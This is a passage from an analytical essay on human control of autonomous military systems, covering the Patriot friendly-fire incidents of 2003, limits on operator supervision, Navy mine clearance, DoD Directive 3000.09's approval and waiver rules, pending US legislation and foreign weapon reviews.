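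A person made that decision, but had very little to check it against. The Tornado's transponder had probably lost power without warning its crew. Patriot could also have used a simpler code that all coalition aircraft carried, but nobody had loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider picture of the airspace. (The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was fighting largely on its own. It does not mean that the software decided to fire.)

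The RAF board found eight contributing factors. One was that the criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile covered every such missile in the world instead of just the ones Iraq might have. Another was that training taught crews to react quickly and trust the system. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the Tornado's changing flight path would probably have led Patriot to reclassify it.

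After the Tornado was shot down, commanders ordered launchers onto standby so that someone would take a second look before each shot. On 2 April, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. In Hawley's account, radar interference had produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, which the officer either did not know or had forgotten, so switching a launcher from standby to ready caused it to fire. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own sensor and found the F/A-18.

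US Central Command gave a somewhat different account. Its summary, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), described two batteries and a command centre that each mistook the aircraft for a missile. Each site's report made the others more confident, and the command centre then ordered two launches. The accounts differ on whether the officer meant to fire. In both, the operators' agreement was much weaker evidence than they thought, because they all relied on similar radars and software.

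### Why Patriot's earlier record did not help

Patriot also did the job it was deployed to do in 2003. Its crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused any damage. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged the missile defence a substantial success.

But coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in the same airspace as those nine missiles. If Patriot had mistaken one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have reported about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones. Its record against Scuds showed that it could hit missiles, but not how often it would report one where there was none. The board noted that Patriot units may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times during the war, so even a very rare error was likely to happen somewhere. A test in which Patriot identified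 3,000 friendly aircraft without a mistake would still have been consistent with about 1,000 errors in a million observations.

The radio identification system had also performed badly in exercises before the war, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) reports on an Army briefing that acknowledged this history and recommended running Patriot manually. The board also wanted operators to have more control.

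More control also has drawbacks. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives before permission could, so the order in effect made Patriot unusable for the rest of the war. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

### How many machines one person can supervise

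Suppose each robot in a group needs 30 seconds of its operator's attention every five minutes. One operator can then handle at most ten robots, and with ten would have no time to answer the radio.

Even ten robots are too many if they need help at unpredictable times. If each needs attention 10% of the time, independently of the others, there is a 26% chance at any moment that at least two need it. With five robots, the chance falls to 8%. The needs are not always independent. A jammer can cut off all ten robots together, and if the operator spends 30 seconds on each, the last will wait four and a half minutes.

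Decisions to fire use up time even faster. Breaking Defense reported that General Mike Murray, then head of the US Army's Futures Command, asked whether anyone could make 100 separate decisions when 100 drones attack at once. At five seconds each, the last decision would come more than eight minutes after the attack began. Murray was willing to let software fire at drones and missiles that met criteria set in advance, but wanted a person involved in any decision to use lethal force against people. That is a sensible place to start, though a target that appears as a missile on a Patriot crew's screen may be a crewed aircraft.

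The arithmetic also holds only if operators use their 30 seconds well, which Hawley doubts. People are very bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right. They stop checking, lose track of the situation and need time to work out what is happening when an alarm sounds. The general who asked for Hawley's help after the shootdowns described the job as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by a minute of panic. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. Automation therefore often calls for more training, but the Army had cut Patriot crews' training after 1991 and staffed the crews with less experienced people.

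Since 2003 the Army has taught crews to question Patriot's output. Hawley still saw similar errors during tests of new software, particularly when a test went off script. A commander could check for over-trust by adding false targets to exercises and counting how many the operators reject. The 3/*n* rule applies to people as well, so an operator who correctly rejects 20 false targets in a row may still accept one in seven.

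Such mistakes also have causes other than inexperience with automation. The crew of the American cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea in December 2024, when a Houthi attack with drones and cruise missiles came earlier than they expected. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes many contributing problems, including stress on the crew.

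### Clearing mines at sea

The US Navy has replaced crewed minehunting ships with largely uncrewed systems, even though its testers could not establish how well the new systems worked. In 2025 it retired four Avenger-class minehunters based in Bahrain, and three larger vessels, called littoral combat ships, took their place. Their minehunting equipment includes a laser detector on a helicopter, devices for destroying mines and an uncrewed boat that tows a sonar. The Navy says the ship can stay outside the mined area while its crew use this equipment. In Military Times' *The US Navy decommissioned Middle East minesweepers last year* (2026), a Navy official called this distance an advantage over the old minehunters. Because the targets are mines, the moral case for the change is about as strong as the case for using machines in bomb disposal, provided the equipment works.

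The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, said in its annual report for 2025 that it could not determine whether the equipment was effective. The Navy had put the laser detector and the helicopter's mine-destroying device into service in 2016 without initial operational tests, and the data it later supplied from routine use were insufficient. The Navy ran no operational tests of the equipment on these ships in 2025.

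The test office had already reported in 2016 that the mine-destroying device could not deal with most of the mines the Navy expected to face, according to Marine Corps Times. In 2022 it found that an uncrewed boat for setting off mines with sound and magnetic fields was available only 29% of the time. If three ships each carried one such boat and the boats broke down independently, all three boats would be unavailable at once 36% of the time. The Navy nonetheless declared the equipment operational in 2023. In Navy Times' *Minesweeping technology in the Middle East is a very good package* (2026), Admiral Daryl Caudle, the Navy's top officer, defended it as very good when fully working, but the test office's doubts were partly about how often it would be fully working.

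During the war with Iran, in the spring of 2026, Iran laid mines in the Strait of Hormuz, and the Navy began clearing them in April. Dee (2026), in *Unmanned MCM systems could help clear mines in the Strait of Hormuz*, reported that Bryan Clark, an analyst at the Hudson Institute, said wargames suggested uncrewed systems could clear the strait within weeks if nobody interfered. The clearance took about four months. In late August Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, announced that the shipping routes were clear and that Navy divers and SEALs had led the work. He did not say how many mines they had removed, according to Slayton (2026) in *Navy has cleared mines from the Strait of Hormuz, CENTCOM says*.

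*How US used Navy divers, underwater drones to clear Strait of Hormuz* (Stephen N R, 2026) reports that uncrewed boats searched for mines with sonar, and divers could then go down to place explosives on them. Uncrewed underwater vehicles can also destroy mines, but slowly. The boats kept people out of most of the searching, but a diver swimming up to a mine is about as exposed as a bomb-disposal operator was before the Wheelbarrow robot was introduced. Robot assaults in Ukraine similarly left part of the job to people, because infantry still had to walk in afterwards.

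There were no reports of American casualties, but that is weak evidence that the diving was safe. The International Maritime Organization had reported about 80 mines in June. If divers made one dive for each mine and nobody was hurt, the risk of injury on each dive could still have been nearly 4%.

The operation does not settle the testers' question either. The Greek news site Newsit, citing the Financial Times, reports that ship-tracking data showed the vessels normally used for clearing mines had been outside the Gulf since early June. The Navy may therefore have done much of the work with parts of the new equipment but without the ships meant to carry it. It is also hard to tell whether the clearance succeeded, because a missed mine goes unnoticed until a ship sets it off.

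### What human judgment adds

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026) argues that people must keep making lethal decisions in ground combat, and begins by recalling one he got wrong. In August 2009 he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight. Intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was following the patrol and getting closer. Snipers reported seeing movement through their scopes, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

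All of Ramos's sources agreed. If three observers are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together only once in a thousand cases. But if they all expect the enemy to appear in the same place, they may be wrong together nearly 10% of the time. The operators who tracked the F/A-18 had this problem, and so did the drone crew in Kabul who watched a white Toyota for eight hours. Requiring another person to approve the shot helps little if that person sees the same information and shares the same expectation.

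Ramos thinks software that combined the sensor feeds and pointed out contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he objects to letting software decide. In a damaged city street, a figure at a window may be hanging out laundry or preparing to shoot, and a child by the road may be playing or planting a bomb. Ramos argues that soldiers interpret such scenes by inferring intentions and weighing the context, while software compares pixels with patterns it has learned. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is less to confuse them.

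The contrast between sky and street is useful but too simple. The sky over Iraq in 2003 was full of friendly aircraft, and the Patriot system misidentified two of them as missiles. The number of things in the area that could be mistaken for a target is a better guide than altitude.

Heller (2023), defending autonomous weapons against this kind of criticism, objects that critics compare machines with an idealised soldier who sees accurately and reasons well. Ramos is less open to that charge than most because the argument starts with a human mistake in a firefight. But that mistake alone cannot show that people should keep the decision. Ramos also needs the claim that people understand a scene in a way software cannot match, however much data and computing power it gets, and one firefight can't establish this. A commander can ask whether the machine does better or worse than the soldiers who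 would otherwise be in that street, but for most streets nobody has tested this.

People also fail when they have plenty of time. An American missile strike on an Iranian school in early 2026 killed more than 150 people. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officials and others familiar with the campaign who blamed human analysts. The school stood inside a Revolutionary Guard compound, and satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. The analysts either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the targeting database. If the people who reviewed the target shortly before the strike looked only at the old information, they would have had little reason to doubt it. Albergotti suggests AI would probably not have made this error. Software that searched the internet or compared images might well have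 caught it, but relying on the same database would have led software to repeat the mistake faster.

Recognising a bad target doesn't always stop someone from shooting at it. In a simulation reported in *To Shoot or Not to Shoot?* (Camacho, Bolton and colleagues, 2023), all four serving soldiers said they recognised when not to shoot, but some of them shot anyway. The experiment had only 14 participants, so it can't show how common this is.

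### Approving each action or setting limits in advance

Some military researchers think that waiting for a person's approval will lose battles. In simulations run by the US Army and the research agency DARPA, soldiers commanding swarms of largely autonomous drones and ground robots kept interrupting the machines. In Breaking Defense's *Let Your Robots Off The Leash*, the researchers complain that a machine that has to send a picture and wait for someone to press a button will lose to one that shoots at once, and cannot act at all if the link fails. They also say that people who direct every move prevent the software from finding tactics they would not have thought of themselves.

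These complaints apply mainly to fights between machines, or against missiles, where seconds matter. They hardly apply to approving the route of a supply robot that takes five hours to arrive. Speed can also kill the wrong people. The Tornado's crew might have lived if the Patriot battery had been slower to fire. The simulations were also much simpler than a battlefield, so a tactic that works well in them may be useless or illegal in a real battle.

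In *Synthesized Command & Control*, Elise Annett and James Giordano (2026) agree that a final approval is inadequate, but for a different reason. By the time a person reviews a strike for approval, the software may already have positioned forces and ranked the targets, leaving the person a narrow list of choices. Requiring approval for every earlier step would lose the speed that made the software attractive. They propose building the commander's intent for the operation into the software beforehand, so that it limits every automated decision. In a monograph from the US Army War College Press, Deveraux (2026) likewise urges the Pentagon to define appropriate human judgment across the whole process of an engagement, instead of focusing too narrowly on what an operator can do after switching the weapon on. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep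 control of decisions made with AI, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

People chose Patriot's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile and built them into its software in advance. The criteria were too broad for Iraq, and the crew who relied on them had little opportunity to notice. Instructions written beforehand can only cover situations that someone foresaw, and the people who write them may be far from where the machine will use them. The commander would need to be able to change the instructions for each operation, and someone would need to test the machine again after each important change.

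Some instructions are much easier to build into a machine than others. A commander can tell a supply robot to stay off the road through the village and to turn back if it has not arrived by dawn. An armed robot can have a boundary beyond which it may not fire and a time after which it must stop. Testers can check these limits fairly quickly, although jamming may keep the robot from determining its location. An instruction to hold fire whenever a person might be a civilian is much harder to write as software, and testers would need thousands of trials in many kinds of streets to learn how often the machine follows it.

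## The approvals an autonomous machine needs

Front-line units cannot run thousands of trials to find out how often a weapon picks the wrong target, so armies try to measure this before sending the weapon to the front. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, sets out the procedure for American weapons with some autonomy. The department first issued the directive in 2012 and released the current version in January 2023.

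The directive sets rules for designing and testing weapons, and requires top Pentagon officials to approve some of them. It does not ban any kind of weapon, although the Congressional Research Service notes that some news reports have suggested otherwise. How much of the directive applies to a machine depends mainly on whether it is armed and who chooses its targets.

### An unarmed supply robot

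The directive does not apply to unarmed vehicles, even if they steer themselves. A robot carrying water could plan its own route and drive 20 kilometres at night with nobody watching, without any of the directive's approvals. The same is presumably true of a robot carrying ammunition to a squad, since it cannot fire the ammunition. Ordinary safety and purchasing rules still apply.

The directive therefore does not restrict the machines that commanders have the strongest duty to send. This is sensible for a robot whose worst likely failure is getting stuck. It is less obviously sensible for an evacuation robot, which could kill the person it carries through a driving error, or for a scouting robot whose pictures are used to aim artillery. Both are unarmed, so the directive leaves them to other rules.

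### A remote-controlled robot with a gun

Suppose the army fits a machine gun to the same vehicle, and an operator aims and fires it from a basement. The directive covers "semi-autonomous" weapons, which engage only the targets that an operator has selected, and Human Rights Watch (2023) counts remotely operated armed drones among them. That seems right, even though a gun aimed by hand arguably has no autonomy to regulate, because the directive exempts remotely operated vehicles only if they are unarmed.

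The robot must therefore meet the directive's general standards. Its design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. It must finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or request further instructions. Testers must check its hardware and software, and recheck them after later changes to make sure that the safety features still work. The operator's screen must show clearly what the machine is doing, what it will do by itself and how to switch its functions on and off. The officer who ordered Patriot launchers to "ready" in 2003, apparently without realising that they would fire, needed this kind of information.

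Military lawyers must also review the weapon before the army buys or modifies it. They check whether its intended use complies with American and international law, especially the law of war. (The Pentagon's ten-day target for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons starts only when the lawyers have the information they need, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*.)

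The remote-controlled robot does not need the senior review, an additional approval by top officials, as long as the army does not intend it to work as an autonomous weapon in any mode. Because this exemption depends on intent, the army could argue that the robot is still semi-autonomous even if its software could choose a target and fire, provided the army fields it only for use with an operator who selects each target. A change of instructions would then be enough to make the robot autonomous. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, calls the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means a critical gap.

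The directive allows the operator to select individual targets or a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A general class, such as every tank of a certain model, does not count as a specific group. On this reading, an operator could tell the robot to attack four soldiers who have just run into a trench and let the software decide whom to shoot first. If the operator instead told it to attack anyone who entered the trench that night, the software would be choosing the targets, and the robot would be an autonomous weapon.

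### A robot that chooses its own targets

A robot that can select and engage targets by itself is an autonomous weapon under the directive even if a person watches and can stop it, although the Congressional Research Service describes human-supervised weapons as a separate category. Such a robot needs the senior review unless its intended use is exempt. The table applies the rules to one robot in five uses.

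| What the robot does by itself | Can a person stop it? | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Shoots down drones attacking a staffed base | Yes | No |
| Shoots down drones attacking deployed supply robots | Yes | No |
| Shoots down drones in either place | No | Yes |
| Disables drones' electronics without physical force | Yes or no | No |
| Shoots soldiers approaching a position | Yes or no | Yes |

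The exemptions for shooting cover only defence against "materiel" (equipment rather than people), and only if an operator can intervene. For bases and crewed vehicles, the attack must also be urgent or involve many weapons at once. These exemptions make sense because incoming drones may leave no time to approve each shot, and destroying one usually kills nobody. The Marine Corps' Bullfrog gun could be exempt from the senior review when defending a base under supervision, even if it fired at drones without waiting for approval.

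Patriot's automatic mode would probably qualify for the exemption as well, because operators could supervise it while it defended bases against missiles. But the aircraft that Patriot shot down in 2003 also counted as materiel, and they had people inside. The exemption depends on what the weapon is meant to attack, so it doesn't protect against misidentification. Testers and lawyers would still have to check an exempt weapon, but the directive would not require the senior officials to approve it.

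A self-targeting version of the robot that held a Ukrainian position for 45 days would need the review, because the most likely attackers were soldiers. It would be exempt if its software fired only at drones that threatened the robot itself and an operator could intervene. A commander could then send the same vehicle and gun to the same trench without the senior officials' approval. Whether a machine needs approval therefore often depends on how it will be used.

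The Pentagon's acquisition rules must require the service to document any decision that a weapon is exempt, before development and again before fielding. If the service is unsure, it can ask the Autonomous Weapon System Working Group, which includes lawyers, testers, AI specialists and military planners. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision, which added the group and a flowchart, lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 without imposing major new limits on autonomous weapons.

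### What the senior officials check

Suppose the army wants a robot that enters a building and decides for itself whom to shoot. Three people must approve the project before formal development: the under secretary of defense for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest-ranking American military officer. Before the army can field the robot, the policy under secretary and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment instead of the one for research and engineering.

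The army cannot avoid the second approval by calling the robot a prototype. Under the directive, fielding means making a weapon available for operational use, however the army bought it. Tests, exercises and experiments do not count as fielding.

Before development, the officials examine the design and plans. They must verify that the robot will stay within the commander's limits on time and area, that the army's plan for using it accounts for the risk to people who are not targets, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. Before fielding, they need evidence from tests under realistic conditions, including enemy action. They must also verify that operators have suitable training, that lawyers have completed a full review, and that someone will monitor changes in how and where the army uses the robot.

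None of these checks has a numerical pass mark. The directive requires more demanding tests where an unintended attack would have worse consequences, but the officials still have to decide whether the building robot needs 300 clean trials or 3,000. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive lacks specific testing protocols for AI. That is fair, although the directive does require testers to establish that any AI in a weapon is robust. It also explains that minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", not avoiding all risk by never firing, but it does not specify how many wrong targets are acceptable.

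"Appropriate" human judgment is just as open to interpretation. In a 2018 paper, the American government called the word flexible and said the right level of judgment can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. According to the Congressional Research Service, the standard requires people to make broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not to control it manually. A commander who chose the building and the hour, and knew how the robot selected targets, might therefore satisfy the standard without seeing anyone before the robot fired.

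This flexibility has some merit. A ship's crew facing twenty missiles cannot exercise judgment the way an operator watching one doorway can, and a fixed rule would probably suit one of them badly. But a flexible standard makes it hard to say that any weapon fails to meet it. Human Rights Watch considers the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security problems of autonomous weapons. The officials could meet part of that criticism by stating in each approval which decisions people must make and what they need to know when they make them.

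### When an approval stops applying

Once approved, the building robot would need a new senior review, before development and again before fielding, if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures changed substantially from those in the original approval. A robot approved for trenches on an empty front would therefore probably need another review before the army used it in a town. This requirement addresses one of the problems with Patriot, whose automatic mode came from a system designed for fighting at the edge of space.

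The army has to recognise when a robot has changed "substantially" and so needs another senior review. Before fielding, testers must show that the army can reprogram the robot quickly enough to correct bad behaviour. If every correction needed a new review, the army could not make corrections quickly, but if none did, a series of small updates could produce a weapon that nobody had approved. Even without a new review, the directive requires testing after changes, including any that a system makes by learning from new data, as the Congressional Research Service explains.

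The directive also requires combatant commanders, who head the largest American military commands, to use each weapon in a way that fits its design, testing, operator training and approval. They must get specific approval before using or modifying an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemption. If a robot is allowed to shoot at drones but not at people, the directive gives a captain no authority to change its target list, even when the captain's position is about to fall.

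### How well the review works

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the senior review stops bad weapons. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through it. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (June 2026) still described the department as largely unforthcoming. The defence secretary must report to Congress every year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, so some legislators should know more than the public does.

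Better evidence exists about the work the review depends on. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, surveyed ten officials in charge of ten military AI projects, some of which identify targets. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six said their teams had found risks in using the projects in operations. That alone is not alarming, since a team that found no risks might not have looked hard. More worryingly, three officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment, and four said the project requirements did not match the Pentagon's responsible-AI principles.

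The sample covers ten of more than 300 projects, some of them at an early stage, so it cannot show how common these problems are. But the directive requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the Pentagon's responsible-AI strategy, so senior officials may have to check a weapon against a strategy that is largely unfinished. By April 2026 the department had yet to complete 29 of its 64 planned actions, according to UA.News' *GAO*, which summarises a Defense News report. The office responsible for the work had filled three of its ten posts, and officials did not expect to fill the rest during a reorganisation.

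### Waivers and what Congress hears

If there is an urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. The request must come from the vice chairman or one of the three under secretaries who take part in the review. The waiver covers only the senior review and its criteria, so the directive's separate requirements for testing and legal review still apply. But the senior officials no longer have to verify that the tests and the legal review took place.

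*National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* requires the defence secretary to report any waiver to the congressional defence committees within 30 days of issuing it. The report must explain the waiver, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver should last. It must be unclassified, but the secretary may add a classified annex. The law also covers "any successor directive", so the Pentagon cannot avoid the requirement just by replacing Directive 3000.09.

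The law gives Congress information but no veto. An army could receive a waiver for a robot, send it into combat and lose it before the committees heard anything. The committees could still ask questions, refuse money for more robots or change the law. A deputy secretary who expects questions may be more careful about granting waivers.

The committees would receive a 30-day notice about a waiver, but not about a robot that was exempt from senior review. If a new directive exempted more weapons, fewer would need waivers and Congress would receive fewer notices. Congress would still learn about the change, because an earlier law requires the secretary to explain any modification of the directive to the same committees within 30 days.

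### The overdue rewrite

The Pentagon's thinking about targeting changed while the 2023 directive remained in force. The targeting doctrine of April 2026 says that humans currently start actions, but it describes a future in which AI starts them while people monitor. It also suggests that the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems". The difference between present and future may help explain the Pentagon official's assurance that a human is "always in the loop", which could be true of current practice.

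According to NDTV, the doctrine also warns that relying on AI alone raises "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not provide them. The Pentagon approved the doctrine without public disclosure, and the public can read only the outdated 2018 version. Doctrine guides how forces plan attacks and would not normally override a departmental directive. A weapon that started an attack under human monitoring would still be autonomous under Directive 3000.09 and would need the senior review unless exempt.

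The directive is now due for replacement. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an update and ordered annual reviews after that. CSIS notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle.

NSPM-11 calls for faster adoption of military AI and directs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A critic of the senior review could call it such a barrier. But the memorandum also requires rigorous testing and reliable, controllable AI. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and "take corrective action as needed". An autonomous weapon with a human on the loop could meet that definition, so the memorandum does not require a person to approve each shot.

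NSPM-11 also requires the government to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can prevent the use of an AI system on which American forces depend. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had adopted a policy that suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) took the order behind that policy to imply that the department would also reassess its own earlier restraints. If suppliers can no longer impose limits, the approvals the directive requires matter more.

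By early December 2026, three months after the deadline, the Pentagon had not published a rewritten directive. It may have issued one without publishing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine, or it may be late. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets dates for choosing the new command's leader and creating careers in robotics, but none of the milestones the article reports is a new directive. For now, the 2023 text is the latest public guide to the approvals an American autonomous weapon needs.

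Whoever writes the new version will have to decide whether to cover software that helps people find and rank targets. Such software might not count as a weapon under the present rules if a person makes the final choice. CSIS argues for treating the whole "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system. This would address the worry that by the time a person approves a strike, software has already narrowed the options. It could also greatly increase the number of systems that need review while most posts in the office for responsible AI are vacant. Tan prefers an update of the current definitions to an overhaul.

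### The unfinished defence bill

Congress may put some of the rules into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for fiscal year 2027 would have the Pentagon "maximize uses" of autonomy. It would also define duties to supervise autonomous weapons, to be able to shut them off and to record what they do. These aims can support each other, since commanders may be more willing to use a machine if they can stop it and examine its actions afterwards. They conflict when the communications link fails, because a weapon that keeps operating may be more useful in battle but harder to shut off.

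A law would be harder for the Pentagon to change than its own directive, because only Congress can amend a law. The department can rewrite the directive itself, and the deputy secretary can waive the senior review it requires. But a legal definition that fits the weapons of 2027 may fit those of 2030 badly, and Congress has trouble passing even the annual defence bill on time. Perhaps the law should set the basic duties and leave the technical details to the directive, since the Pentagon must now review those every year anyway.

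The committee approved its bill by 18 votes to 9 on 12 June 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. The bill would also authorise a separate command for autonomous systems. An attempt to begin debate in the full Senate failed on 14 July. Democrats opposed it, and their leader, Chuck Schumer, cited military action against Iran and the bill's overall cost, not its rules on autonomy. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House of Representatives passed its own version on 22 July. That version includes a programme for reporting and investigating failures of military AI.

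Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, sees both versions as attempts to check the Pentagon's power over policy. But the two chambers must agree on a single text before it can become law. Richman (2026), in *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*, reports that on 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, began the procedure for a large package that might include the defence bill. Thune said negotiations were continuing and the text might come out that weekend. The committee's definitions were therefore still proposals, and either chamber could drop or weaken them.

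### Reviews in other countries

International talks have not produced a common approval procedure. States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under a United Nations convention on conventional weapons, and in 2017 they set up a formal group of government experts. The group agreed on eleven non-binding principles in 2019. It has considered proposals for political declarations and regulation, but the Congressional Research Service recorded no treaty governing these weapons as of March 2026. About 30 countries want a ban. The United States does not support one, and because the forum works by consensus, a single government can block an agreement.

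The United States has instead promoted a voluntary declaration on responsible military AI, which 58 states had endorsed by November 2024. States can endorse the declaration more easily because it is not a treaty, but it does not require them to test a particular robot or let another country see the results.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I already requires states that have joined the protocol to conduct a legal review of any new weapon they study, develop, acquire or adopt, to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol, but Directive 3000.09 requires a similar review. Besides legality, the American senior review covers whether operators understand the weapon and whether it will keep to the commander's intentions.

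The qualification "in some or all circumstances" matters for autonomous weapons. Burgoon's imaginary weapon, for example, was much more likely to pick a civilian in a populated town than on a front line that most civilians had left. To judge such a weapon, lawyers need the testers' error rates and a description of where the army will use it, as well as its design. They may reasonably approve it for the front line and reject it for the town. Article 36 does not require states to publish these reviews, and no international body checks them.

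Britain has joined the protocol and carries out Article 36 reviews. Its 2022 policy on military AI also requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean a person supervising the weapon as it operates or setting its limits beforehand, so the British standard leaves about as much to judgment as the American one. If Britain wanted to buy the American building robot, it would still have to make its own legal assessment, and British lawyers could reach a different conclusion from the same test results the three officials in Washington used.

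## How different authorities pull the same commander in different directions

A commander may use a weapon once it has the required approvals, but the people who can reward or punish that commander may disagree about whether to use it on a particular occasion.

Social scientists describe delegation as a relationship between a principal, who wants something done, and an agent, who does it. The principal cannot watch everything the agent does and therefore relies on rules, reports, rewards and punishments. An agent who is unsure what to do can ask the principal, but one with several principals may get clear answers that contradict each other.

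### Several principals and one agent

The American political scientist Deborah Avant applied this idea to armies in *Political Institutions and Military Change* (1994). A British cabinet normally controls Parliament, so the British army takes its direction from one source. The US Constitution divides control between the president, who commands the armed forces, and Congress, which funds them and writes the laws that govern them. Avant argues that this division helps explain why the US Army could resist President Kennedy's demands to prepare for guerrilla war in Vietnam. In a later article, she attributed American officers' reluctance to intervene abroad in the 1990s partly to disagreement among civilian leaders. When any decision will displease some of those leaders, officers have more room to follow their own preference, which is usually for caution.

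The cautious choice between soldiers and a robot isn't obvious. Sending soldiers is familiar and breaks no rule about new weapons, but it may get more people killed.

Peter Feaver's *Armed Servants* (2003) argues that officers decide whether to obey civilians partly by estimating how likely the civilians are to discover disobedience and how severely they would punish it. The same reasoning applies to a commander whose two overseers want opposite things. Suppose a commander's superiors want a new robot used, but the testers have doubts about it. If the commander leaves the robot behind, there is a 50% chance that the superiors notice, which would do two points of damage to the commander's career. If the commander sends it, there is a 5% chance of an accident and an investigation that would do 30 points of damage. The expected damage is 1.0 for leaving the robot and 1.5 for sending it, so a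 commander who thought only about blame would leave it.

Now suppose the superiors demand a written reason every time a commander leaves the robot behind. They are then certain to notice, the expected damage from leaving it rises to 2.0, and the same commander sends it. The robot is no safer than before, and nobody has ordered the commander to use it. (The numbers are invented, and real commanders also care about their soldiers and about civilians.)

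### Two September nights and days in Afghanistan

Commanders in Afghanistan learned in 2009 that they could get into trouble for using too much force or too little. In July General Stanley McChrystal, who led the NATO force there, ordered leaders to limit air strikes on houses and other places where civilians were likely to be. Troops could still call for a strike in self-defence if they had no other option. McChrystal thought killing civilians would turn Afghans against the force and so lose the war.

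On 4 September Georg Klein, a German colonel near Kunduz, had American aircraft bomb two fuel tankers that the Taliban had stolen. The bombs killed dozens of civilians. German prosecutors investigated Klein but dropped the case, and a minister and the country's top general lost their jobs over the affair. Four days later, the Taliban ambushed American trainers and Afghan troops in the Ganjgal valley, and a command post failed to give them the artillery and air support they asked for. Five Americans died. Investigators blamed leaders at the command post, and officers there received reprimands.

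Soldiers and some members of Congress complained that the limits were getting Americans killed. When General David Petraeus took over in 2010, he kept the limits but barred subordinates from tightening them without his approval. That suggests some subordinates had been adding their own restrictions, as people tend to do when they expect more blame for approving a strike than for refusing one.

McChrystal's commanders had to balance danger to soldiers against danger to civilians. Robots change this problem but don't remove it. Commanders with an armed robot can keep their soldiers out of danger, but must then explain to everyone else why they sent a machine.

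### Who would object to what

Suppose an American commander has to hold a position overnight and can send either four soldiers or a robot with a gun. The robot's software chooses its targets, and senior officials have approved it for this kind of use. The table lists who might fault the commander afterwards.

| What happens | Who might object | Likely complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers go and return safely | Superiors who want machines used more | The commander left a robot idle and was lucky |
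| Soldiers go and some are killed | Superiors, legislators, the soldiers' families | The robot could have taken the risk |
| The robot goes and holds the position | Testers, lawyers, auditors, perhaps the supplier | One good night does not show that the robot was safe to use there |
| The robot goes and shoots civilians or allies | Courts, legislators, allies, the host government, superiors | A person would have held fire |

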